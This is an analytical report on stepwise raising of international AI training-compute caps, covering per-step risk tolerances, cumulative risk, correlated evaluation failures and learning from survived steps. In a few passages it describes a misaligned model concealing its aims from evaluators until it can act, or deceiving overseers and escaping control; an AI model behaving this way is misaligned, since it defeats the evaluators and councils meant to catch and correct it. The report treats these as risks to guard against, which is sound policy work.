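# Per-Step Risk Tolerance and Cumulative Risk in Stepwise AI Compute Escalation

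## What does each gate on a compute ladder accept?

A compute ladder is a planned series of increases in the amount of computation that an international agreement permits for training an AI model. Training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is one of the main inputs to a model's capability, alongside algorithms and data. Governments could plausibly police it, because training the most capable models, known as frontier training, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Several groups have therefore proposed agreements that would halt frontier training by capping the compute of any single run. Most of these groups expect the halt to end eventually, and a ladder is one way to end it. The parties raise the cap, evaluate the resulting models, and decide whether to raise it again.

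Each of those decisions means accepting some remaining chance of catastrophe, here meaning an irreversible global disaster such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. A chance that seems tolerable for one approval may seem less so when it is repeated over a dozen. The central questions are how these chances add up and who decides how much is too much.

No agreement of this kind is in force. In July 2026 an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter did not ask any company to slow down now, Fortune (2026) reported.

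### Why a halt might end in steps

Nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A modest increase in the compute cap gives evaluators a new model to study before anyone trains a much larger one, a pause they would not get if the parties ended a halt by lifting the cap outright.

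The parties could also keep the cap permanently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which a contributor to one proposal summarizes it, gives several reasons against a very long halt. Arms-control deals break down over time. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. A country might also hide some of its chips, perhaps 1.5 percent of the existing stock, and secretly train a military AI on them, although the plan's forecasters think such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a university's computers could train a system that now requires a data centre the size of a city.

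In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements and argue that if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, the ability to find hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A halt therefore provides time, but probably not unlimited time. This is a reason to plan how to raise compute in steps, but it doesn't determine how many steps there should be.

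### An illustrative ladder

Suppose an agreement initially caps each training run at 10^26 FLOP and, if all goes well, eventually raises the cap to 10^30, ten thousand times higher. This ladder is hypothetical, but its starting cap matches the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded.

The parties could raise the cap across this range in steps of different sizes. Doubling it each time takes 14 steps. The first 13 bring the cap to about 8.2 × 10^29, and the last is shortened to stop at the top of the range. Fourfold increases take 7 steps, the last also shortened, and tenfold increases take exactly 4. The total increase is the same in every case, but someone has to approve each step, so smaller steps require more approvals.

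A *step* is one increase on the ladder, such as the move from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A *gate* is the decision, made after evaluation, on whether to allow the next step. For example, a council might read the test results for models at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and vote on whether to permit 4 × 10^26. A gate doesn't have to be part of a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single project to build human-level AI, includes mandatory reports whenever training compute passes set thresholds, and risk levels above which development must stop.

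### Why approval never means zero risk

*Residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe that remains after all required safeguards are in place. For example, if assessors estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next model permanently escapes human control despite monitoring, security and outside testing, that chance is the step's residual risk.

No evaluation brings the risk to zero, partly because evaluators can only try a sample of what a model might meet. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a case from work by Zou and colleagues (2025). Well-paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. The team then opened the system to a public challenge, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. That experiment concerned misuse by humans, and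 a model that works against its evaluators would be even harder to examine. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that a capable and misaligned system might understand its situation and conceal the problem until concealment no longer served it. If it did, tests during that time would not reveal the misalignment.

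The council also has to extrapolate at each gate, because the evaluators have studied models below the current cap and the council is deciding about models above it, which do not exist yet. Mathematical proof might one day reduce the need to extrapolate. Finke discusses research on systems that provably satisfy safety requirements, but notes that many people in the field treat such systems as intractable, and some of the proofs would only bound the probability of harm.

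Some risk always remains, so every gate that ever approves a step has a *per-step tolerance*, the highest residual risk at which it will do so. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a council approves a step whose risk its assessors estimate at 1 in 2,000 and refuses one they estimate at 1 in 500. A council that votes on whether a model is "safe enough" without stating a figure also applies a tolerance, but outsiders cannot check it and it may change from one vote to the next.

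*Cumulative risk* is the probability of a catastrophe at some point on the ladder. If each of fourteen steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, given that none happened at an earlier step, the cumulative risk is about 1.4 percent.

Risk can also be measured over time. A *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, any year that begins safely has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. Whether a gate should limit risk per step or per year depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risk from state risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Step risk* comes from the advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. The first model at 10^27 FLOP might deceive its overseers and escape their control, whether the parties took one year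 or five to reach that scale. Bostrom compared this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. *State risk* accrues for as long as systems of a given capability exist. Every year that a model of that size stays in use is another year in which somebody might steal it and build a weapon with its help.

A council that approves a step at a gate accepts two risks. The first is the danger of the advance itself. The second is the ongoing danger from the new systems, which lasts until the world withdraws them or learns to live with them safely. If the council asks only whether the training run could go wrong, it counts only part of the risk it is accepting.

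### What the proposals say about raising a cap

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the strictest of the detailed proposals. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The halt on larger runs might last decades. The parties could change both limits while negotiating the agreement or after it takes effect.

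An earlier treaty draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, is more specific about who would do this. A technical secretariat may modify the thresholds, and an executive council may, by a two-thirds vote, permit particular activities above 10^24 FLOP, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, if the director-general judges them safe. The draft also sets a gate for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A country must report each run before it begins, and if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved unless the agency has asked for more time. This default is surprisingly permissive, though it applies to runs the drafters consider comparatively safe.

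The conditions for resuming that Finke quotes from the MIRI proposal include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". These conditions concern the state of knowledge and institutions and include no probability. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction "unacceptable" and point out that nuclear regulators and others demand stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Taken literally, the comparison suggests a tolerance below 1 in 1,000, but it does not set a limit, and a council at a gate could not apply it as it stands.

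Anthony Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training, and would limit running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second. An international agency could lower the cap as better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. It could also raise the cap if it considered this "safe and advisable", and Aguirre suggests a standard such as provable safety guarantees. Below the cap, developers of the most general and autonomous systems would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that the risk of major harm stays "below authorized levels". Those levels could be numerical, but Aguirre gives no figures. "Major harm" may also differ from catastrophe as this report uses the term, so a tolerance set for one might not apply to the other.

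Plan A, the recommendation in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), most resembles a ladder. The United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040, whereas the group's scenario otherwise has it arriving in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would set a ceiling on capability, raise it together at the same rate, and then pause in the mid-2030s with systems about as capable as the best human experts. The ceiling limits what models can do, which depends only partly on compute.

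*AI 2040* is less clear about how the two governments would settle a disputed step. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both sides agree to a ban. The general rule bans a practice everywhere when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that this is not a decision procedure, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without one. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought the loose version was better than no deal. The reply is a fair defence of Plan A against the status quo, but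 the objection matters for risk tolerances, because if bargaining decides each case, the risk a step may carry depends on what the stronger parties will accept at the time.

### Finke's relaxation conditions

Finke's paper is the most direct treatment of how to end a compute limit. He assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training compute, and he models its end as a series of gradual increases in the limit. A *relaxation condition* triggers an increase when it is met. A *termination condition* ends the agreement for good, and Finke treats it as a special case of a relaxation condition because a high enough limit amounts to no limit.

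One search for precedents in arms control and environmental law covered the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the START and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on ozone with its Montreal Protocol. None of them specified criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had done its job. They mostly set out how a state may leave early. START ran for 15 years with an option to extend, and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Under the Paris Agreement, a country can give notice after three years and is out a year later. A compute ladder would therefore need a test for when the danger has shrunk enough, which the drafters of these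 treaties never had to write.

Finke grades several candidate tests on accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability, respect for sovereignty, and precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor measure of danger. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scores highest on accuracy but is harder to prove beyond dispute. An absence of AI accidents is easy enough to check, but accidents among capped models are weak evidence about uncapped ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage them.

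Finke also considers asking a council of experts to forecast the likelihood of an outcome such as human extinction over 25 years, with and without the agreement. This would give decision-makers a probability for each case, but no maximum acceptable probability for either. He also expects friction because governments may be more or less cautious than their experts. He ultimately recommends postponing the question by having the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

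### The missing number

None of these provisions for raising a cap sets a numerical risk tolerance for each step or for the whole ladder. The closest figure to a total is Kokotajlo's estimate, in the 80,000 Hours interview, of a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if governments carried out Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but the estimate is a forecast and does not require any gate to refuse a step. In a separate proposal for regulating American companies, his group suggested its only explicit ceiling on catastrophic risk, less than 1 percent per company per month. That ceiling does not specify how much risk a single step may carry.

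## How do small risks at each gate add up?

A council that applies the same risk tolerance at every gate also limits the total risk of the ladder, even if nobody calculates that limit. The calculation is simple when the steps are independent, but it needs more care when the gates share evaluators and methods, or when the council learns from one step before deciding on the next.

### Equal risks

Suppose every step carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, regardless of how the other steps turn out. The world survives the first step with probability 0.99, the first two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n steps with probability 0.99^n. The cumulative risk is the remainder. If p is the risk of each step, it equals

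1 − (1 − p)^n

When the risks are small and the ladder is short, the cumulative risk of n steps that each carry risk p is close to n × p, so a council can add the risks of the steps together. Addition always gives a slightly high answer because it double-counts cases in which two different steps would each have caused a catastrophe. The error grows with the total risk.

| Number of gates | Sum of the risks, at 1 percent per gate | Cumulative risk, at 1 percent per gate | Cumulative risk, at 0.1 percent per gate |
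|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 14 | 14% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 9.5% |

At 1 percent per gate, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not at the 69th gate.

A council can also use the formula in reverse to find the risk limit for each step. To keep the total at R over n steps of equal risk, it must limit each step to 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). On the illustrative ladder, a total of 1 percent allows 0.072 percent per gate (about 1 in 1,400) over the 14 doublings, 0.14 percent over the 7 fourfold steps, and 0.25 percent over the 4 tenfold steps. A tenfold jump may well carry more risk than a doubling, so the looser limit on tenfold steps doesn't make them safer.

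### Unequal risks

Steps will not all be equally dangerous. The chance of surviving a ladder is then the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on, and logarithms turn this product into a sum. Give each step a hazard h = −ln(1 − p). For small risks h and p are almost the same: a 1 percent risk has a hazard of 0.01005. Add the hazards of all the steps to get the cumulative hazard H, and the cumulative risk is

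1 − e^(−H)

State risk fits into the same formula, because a hazard rate multiplied by the time it lasts is also a hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A cumulative hazard, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

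When steps carry unequal risks, the cumulative risk depends mostly on the riskiest step. If thirteen steps carry a 0.1 percent risk each and the last carries 5 percent, the cumulative risk is 6.2 percent. Halving the risk of the last step would lower the total to 3.8 percent, while removing all the risk from the first thirteen would lower it only to 5 percent.

Danger may well be concentrated near the top of a compute ladder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rapid, unregulated climb in AI capability with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range. Under those assumptions, the first half carries a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, and a world that got through it would still face a 65 percent chance in the second half. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, but they show how a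 council could get halfway up a ladder without an accident and still have most of the risk ahead.

### A series with no end

The illustrative ladder stops at 10^30 FLOP, but a real one might go on, and state risk continues after the last step. If the risk per period, p, never falls, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n periods, (1 − p)^n, approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year gives a cumulative risk of about 5 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 1,000. A constant tolerance therefore fails in the long run if a council uses all of it at every gate.

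If no single step is certain to be fatal, survival over an endless series of steps has a positive probability only if the risks sum to a finite number. This follows from the hazard formula, since e^(−H) is above zero exactly when H is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build an economic model of technological risk on the same condition in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

The risks therefore have to fall fast enough. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works out several cases for anything that has to last, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization. If the hazard is multiplied by a constant b, less than 1, each period, the endless series carries only as much risk as 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting level. For example, if the first step carries a 1 percent risk and the hazard falls by a tenth at each later step, infinitely many steps carry the same total risk as ten steps at 1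 percent, or 9.6 percent. If the hazard of the nth step is the first step's divided by n², the total is lower still, equal to about 1.6 steps at the starting level.

If the risk at each step is the first step's risk divided by n instead of n², catastrophe is eventually certain, because the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But with a first-step risk of 1 percent, the cumulative risk would take roughly 10^30 steps to reach one half. The finite-sum condition is therefore a good test of a rule that is supposed to hold forever, but a poor guide to whether fourteen steps are safe.

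Eubanks also considers someone who backs up data on hard drives in separate places, adds one drive every year, and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year, the data have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, because all the drives would have to fail in the same year for the data to be lost. This assumes the drives fail independently. If there is also any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a comet strike, the chance of lasting forever is zero again.

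### When gates share a flaw

The gates on a compute ladder are unlikely to be independent, because the same council would probably rely on the same laboratories, test suites and theory of how models misbehave at each one. A flaw in any of these could make several gates fail together.

The total risk still has an upper limit. Suppose that, before the parties take any steps, we assign each step a probability that taking it would cause a catastrophe. By Boole's inequality, a basic result in probability, the chance that at least one step would cause a catastrophe is at most the sum of these probabilities, however the risks depend on one another. For fourteen steps at 1 percent each, the total is at most 14 percent.

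The total can, however, be much lower. Suppose the only danger is a 1 percent chance that the shared evaluation method is unsound, in which case every step would be catastrophic. Each step still has a 1 percent chance of being catastrophic. But because either all the steps are catastrophic or none are, the total over fourteen gates is also 1 percent, compared with 13 percent if the gates were independent. The total reaches its upper limit of 14 percent when at most one step can be catastrophic and nobody knows which.

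So for a given risk at each gate, the total risk is lower when failures share a cause. A council's reliance on one evaluation method can be such a cause, but the council also uses that method to estimate the risk at each gate. If the method is unsound, those estimates may all be too low.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple way to include that possibility. Assessors claim that a system's chance of failure is at most q_L. They have confidence P that the claim is right, and if it is wrong they trust only some much higher bound, q_H. The risk they should then assume is at most

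P × q_L + (1 − P) × q_H

If the claimed failure rate is one in a billion, confidence in that claim is 99 percent, and the fallback rate if the claim is wrong is one in a thousand, the overall failure rate is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1 percent doubt, so proving a lower claimed rate with the same confidence would hardly reduce it. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful assessments were badly wrong.

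The same reasoning applies to the tolerance of 0.072 percent that would keep a 14-step ladder at 1 percent. Suppose the evaluators report that figure at each gate, but there is a 1 percent chance that their method is unsound, in which case the real risk is 10 percent per step. The risk at the first gate is then about 0.17 percent, more than twice the tolerance. The total over the ladder is about 1.8 percent, even though the evaluators honestly reported a risk within the tolerance at every gate.

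A tolerance can still cap the total risk when gates share flaws, if the council applies it to the chance of catastrophe at each step given everything known by then, including uncertainty about its own methods. If that chance never exceeds p, the probability of surviving n steps is at least (1 − p)^n, even if the steps are not independent. In the example with a single fatal flaw, the risk estimated this way is 1 percent at the first gate and zero at all the others, because surviving the first step would prove the method sound. Shared flaws therefore affect the formula less than they affect the council's ability to estimate the risk at each gate.

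Common causes do more direct harm inside a single gate, where a set of redundant safeguards fails only if all of them fail. Dependence makes that more likely, even though it lowers the chance of at least one failure, which is enough to make a ladder fail. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection. They then compare seven real techniques for aligning AI systems and tentatively conclude that many of their failure modes overlap.

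Extra evaluators run into the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Let g be the chance that a component shared by all the auditors, such as the underlying model, blinds them to a fault, and let q be the chance that an auditor misses the fault for reasons of its own. The fault then escapes k auditors with probability

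g + (1 − g) × q^k

If g is 1 percent and q is 10 percent, one auditor misses the fault about 11 percent of the time, two both miss it about 2 percent of the time, and three all miss it about 1.1 percent of the time. Adding more auditors built on the same components can't bring the figure below 1 percent, but adding one built on different components could.

Even that might not make the auditors independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote twenty-seven versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists later explained that some inputs are hard for everyone. Several national teams might likewise overlook the same danger in a new model, even if they shared no code.

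A council that doubts that the claims within a gate are independent can use Boole's inequality there as well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a "sum of doubts" method for safety cases, which adds up the doubts about the individual claims. For example, an argument might depend on three claims: that monitors will detect any new kind of cyberattack within a day, that staff will revise the safety case within five days, and that they can take the system offline within one more day. With 2 percent doubt about each claim, the doubt about the conclusion is at most 6 percent. The true figure may be lower, because all three claims may depend on the same budget and people and so fail together. One drawback of the method is that an argument that states more of its assumptions gets a worse score than one that leaves them unstated.

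### Learning from steps that went well

The calculations so far have mostly treated p as a known number. In practice the council would be unsure of p, and each step that passes without a catastrophe is some evidence that p is low. How much the council learns depends on what it believed at the start.

Suppose p is the same at every gate, but unknown. One way to describe the uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p with two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the risk to assume at the next gate. Every survived step adds 1 to b and leaves a unchanged, so after n survivals the risk at the next gate is

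a/(a + b + n)

Two assessors might both put the risk of the first step at 1 percent but hold different beliefs about p. The first uses Beta(1, 99), which gives a 9 percent chance that p is below 0.1 percent and less than a 1 percent chance that it is above 5 percent. The second thinks the steps are probably very safe but might be very dangerous, and uses Beta(0.1, 9.9), which gives about a two in three chance that p is below 0.1 percent and about a 6 percent chance that it is above 5 percent.

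For the assessor with Beta(1, 99), the chance of surviving fourteen steps is 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 112/113. This simplifies to 99/113, so the cumulative risk is 12.4 percent. The same calculation for Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives 8.7 percent.

| Belief about the risk per gate | First gate | Total over 14 gates | Next gate, after 14 survivals | Next 14 gates, after 14 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 percent | 1% | 13.1% | 1% | 13.1% |
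| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 12.4% | 0.88% | 11.0% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 8.7% | 0.42% | 4.6% |
| 1 percent chance that every step is fatal, otherwise none | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All four beliefs imply the same risk at the first gate, so a council that looked only at the next step could not tell them apart. The totals differ because an unknown risk shared by all the gates is itself a common cause. When more of an assessor's uncertainty is about whether the whole ladder is safe or dangerous, the assessor learns more from surviving a step, and the total risk is lower.

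Such learning still fails the test for an endless series. With Beta(1, 99), the risks at successive gates are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The same is true of Beta(0.1, 9.9). To pass, the assessor would have to give some probability to p being exactly zero, as engineers sometimes do for software that may contain no faults. It is hard to justify such a belief about steps towards systems that nobody has built yet.

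The figures in the table also depend heavily on the starting beliefs, because fourteen survivals are very little data. Without a prior, fourteen safe steps rule out only risks above about 19 percent per step at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out risks above 1 percent would take 299 safe steps, and ruling out risks above the tolerance of 0.072 percent would take about 4,200.

Engineers have met this difficulty with self-driving cars. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Someone already 90 percent sure that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than that would still need 69 million. In their 2024 paper, assessors who begin 80 percent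 confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions need about 1,000 accident-free missions before they can assume a risk as low as 1 in 10,000 for the next.

The 2022 paper also warns against choosing a prior for its mathematical convenience, which is what makes Beta distributions popular. Bishop and colleagues ask assessors only for a claim they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the risk is below some target, and then find the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. They use this method to plan how quickly a fleet of vehicles may grow. If a few cars drive without accidents, that justifies putting more on the road for a limited time, and the process repeats. This is close to what a compute ladder is supposed to do, except that the type of car stays the same, while the AI system changes as compute increases.

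### When earlier steps say little about later ones

Each step on a compute ladder changes the system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software (2026)* describes extensions of these methods that carry evidence across a change in a vehicle's software, but they require grounds for believing that the change was an improvement. Each new model on the ladder is more capable by design, and assuming that it is no worse would be circular, because the question at the gate is whether the added capability makes it more dangerous.

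Suppose that danger begins only above a capability level that models reach at about 10^29 FLOP. On the illustrative ladder, nine doublings take the cap to about 5 × 10^28, and the tenth takes it past 10^29. The first nine steps are then harmless, and surviving them provides no evidence about the last five. If each of those five carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of catastrophe on the rest of the ladder is 4.9 percent, the same as at the start. An assessor who began with Beta(0.1, 9.9) and treated all the gates alike would by then have mistakenly cut the estimated risk at the next gate from 1 percent to about 0.53 percent.

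A threshold is a concern for two specific reasons. Alignment techniques could all work up to some level of capability and stop working beyond it, which Dung and Mai list as one way they could fail together. Kokotajlo describes a model that hides its aims until it can act on them, which would also produce a run of uneventful steps followed by a dangerous one.

The council could allow for this by giving some weight to the possibility of a threshold from the start. If it thinks there is an even chance that the lower steps resemble the higher ones, it should reduce its estimate by only about half as much. Survived steps would still be evidence, and they would be stronger evidence if evaluators could show that the new model is similar to the old ones in the respects that matter. Evaluators could not determine this from the size of the jump in compute alone.

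Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that a clean test record can lower confidence even when the system stays the same. They study assessors who suspect that one run of a program may affect the next, so that successes and failures come in clusters. In some cases, a long record without failures eventually makes these assessors less confident that the program is reliable, and a record with a few failures would have left them more confident. They would expect a clean record from a reliable program, but also from an unreliable one whose failures come in clusters, if no cluster has begun yet. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessors have enough confidence in the program beforehand. Their examples, nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars, get thousands or millions of trials, so for a fourteen-step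 ladder the result is mainly a warning about how much prior confidence matters.

### What survivors cannot observe

A more philosophical objection to taking comfort from survival is that nobody could look back on a ladder that had ended in human extinction. Every council that reviews its record will find no such catastrophe in it, so perhaps the record is worthless as evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made this kind of argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions. People estimate these risks from how often such events happened in the past. But observers can exist only on a planet whose history allowed them to, so they argued that the historical frequency systematically understates the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same concern in 2005. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a way to put an upper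 limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes without relying on the Earth's survival as evidence.

In the best-known example from the 2010 paper, a catastrophe strikes with probability 0.5 in each period, and humanity survives it with probability 0.1. Each period has a 0.5 probability of passing without a catastrophe and a 0.05 probability of containing one that humanity survives. Among the periods that leave survivors, only 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, contains a catastrophe. Survivors see a frequency of 1/11, but the true probability is 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher.

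Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. Given that they survived, a frequency of 1/11 points to a true chance well above 1/11. But the calculation leaves out the fact that they survived for so long, which is strong evidence that the true chance is low. Thomas shows that over a long record the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

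Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen the Earth's inhabitants die out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she should treat their long survival as a sign that the risk is low. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes. Thomas sees no reason why their estimates should differ merely because the person on Earth would not have been alive to see extinction.

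*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an example with two guns to argue that surviving a risk is evidence that the risk was low. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. If survival were no evidence, the player would have no reason to keep the gun. A commenter replied that the analysis should count only the worlds in which someone is alive to make it, but later added that they no longer endorsed this argument. The post allows that the anthropic shadow could be real under some theories of how people should reason about their own existence, in which they treat themselves as a random sample only from observers across many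 planets who live at the same point in their planet's history.

The critics seem to be right, and the example of the guns is hard to answer for anyone who has to decide what to do next. A council may count survived steps as evidence, within the limits that apply to any small sample of changing systems. On a short ladder, the dispute makes little practical difference. An assessor who starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior would put the risk of the fifteenth step at 0.88 percent if survival counts as evidence and at 1 percent if it doesn't.

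The argument matters even less if the council also records near misses, such as a model that escapes its developers' control and is caught in time. If there are two such incidents in fourteen steps, and assessors believe that one incident in ten would end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is about 1.4 percent per step on Thomas's analysis, which uses the observed frequency of incidents without correction. The correction he rejects would raise the risk to about 1.6 percent. The factor of 5.5 appears only when nine incidents in ten are fatal, and a ladder with incidents that deadly would probably leave few survivors.

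## Can each step be judged on its own?

A council votes on one step at a time. If the next step seems worth its risk today, the council may reasonably ask why the dangers of earlier steps should matter.

### The case for looking only ahead

Once a step has passed without catastrophe, its danger is over, and stopping now would not undo the risk already taken. The council only has to decide whether the next increase in compute, and whatever follows from it, would be better than staying at the current level. That depends on the future consequences of each option. Economists similarly advise ignoring money that has already been spent and can't be recovered.

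The council also knows more than the people who planned the ladder. By the tenth gate, it has nine new generations of models to study, along with better tests and perhaps better theory. A limit on total risk set at the start reflects the planners' guesses about the steps' dangers and benefits. If the models turn out to cure diseases faster than the planners expected, keeping the old limit could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

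This reasoning can justify a large cumulative risk. Suppose each step adds benefits worth 2 percent of everything humanity had at the start and carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the earlier gains. A council that maximises expected value would take the first step, because 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1. It would take 49 steps in all and be indifferent about the fiftieth. By then the world has almost doubled in value, and a 1 percent chance of losing it cancels out the expected gain. The cumulative risk of those 49 steps is 39 percent.

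The calculation is internally consistent, so anyone who finds 39 percent outrageous has to reject one of its inputs. The most plausible one to reject is the assumption that people should trade benefits against extinction at a fixed rate.

Although past risks drop out of the calculation, the risks of steps beyond the next one still belong in it. A step to 10^28 FLOP makes a step to 2 × 10^28 possible, and perhaps hard to refuse, so a council that weighs only the next training run leaves out some of the future risk.

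### The self-torturer

A series of choices can end badly even if each one looks right at the time. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are too small for him to feel. Each week he may experiment with the settings, then either stay where he is or permanently move up one. Every move up earns him $10,000.

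At each setting the self-torturer seems to do better by taking the money, since he can't tell the next setting from the present one. But the highest settings are excruciating, and if he reached them he would gladly give back his $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him comparing the device to eating one more bite, smoking one more puff and enjoying one more idle moment.

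One reply is that the man's preferences are at fault. Standard rational choice theory requires preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. If the man ranked all 1,001 settings transitively, there would be at least one setting that no other was better than. Moving up from it would not make him better off, even though he could not feel the difference. He should then stop at a particular setting, although he might never know which.

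Quinn thought instead that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he reaches it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman connect the puzzle with vagueness and planning, according to *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), The Varsity's report on a Toronto talk. No particular setting turns bearable pain into unbearable pain, so a plan has to pick a stopping point. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that each advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he should always advance. An option can satisfy his preferences better and still fail some other condition for being what he ought to do.

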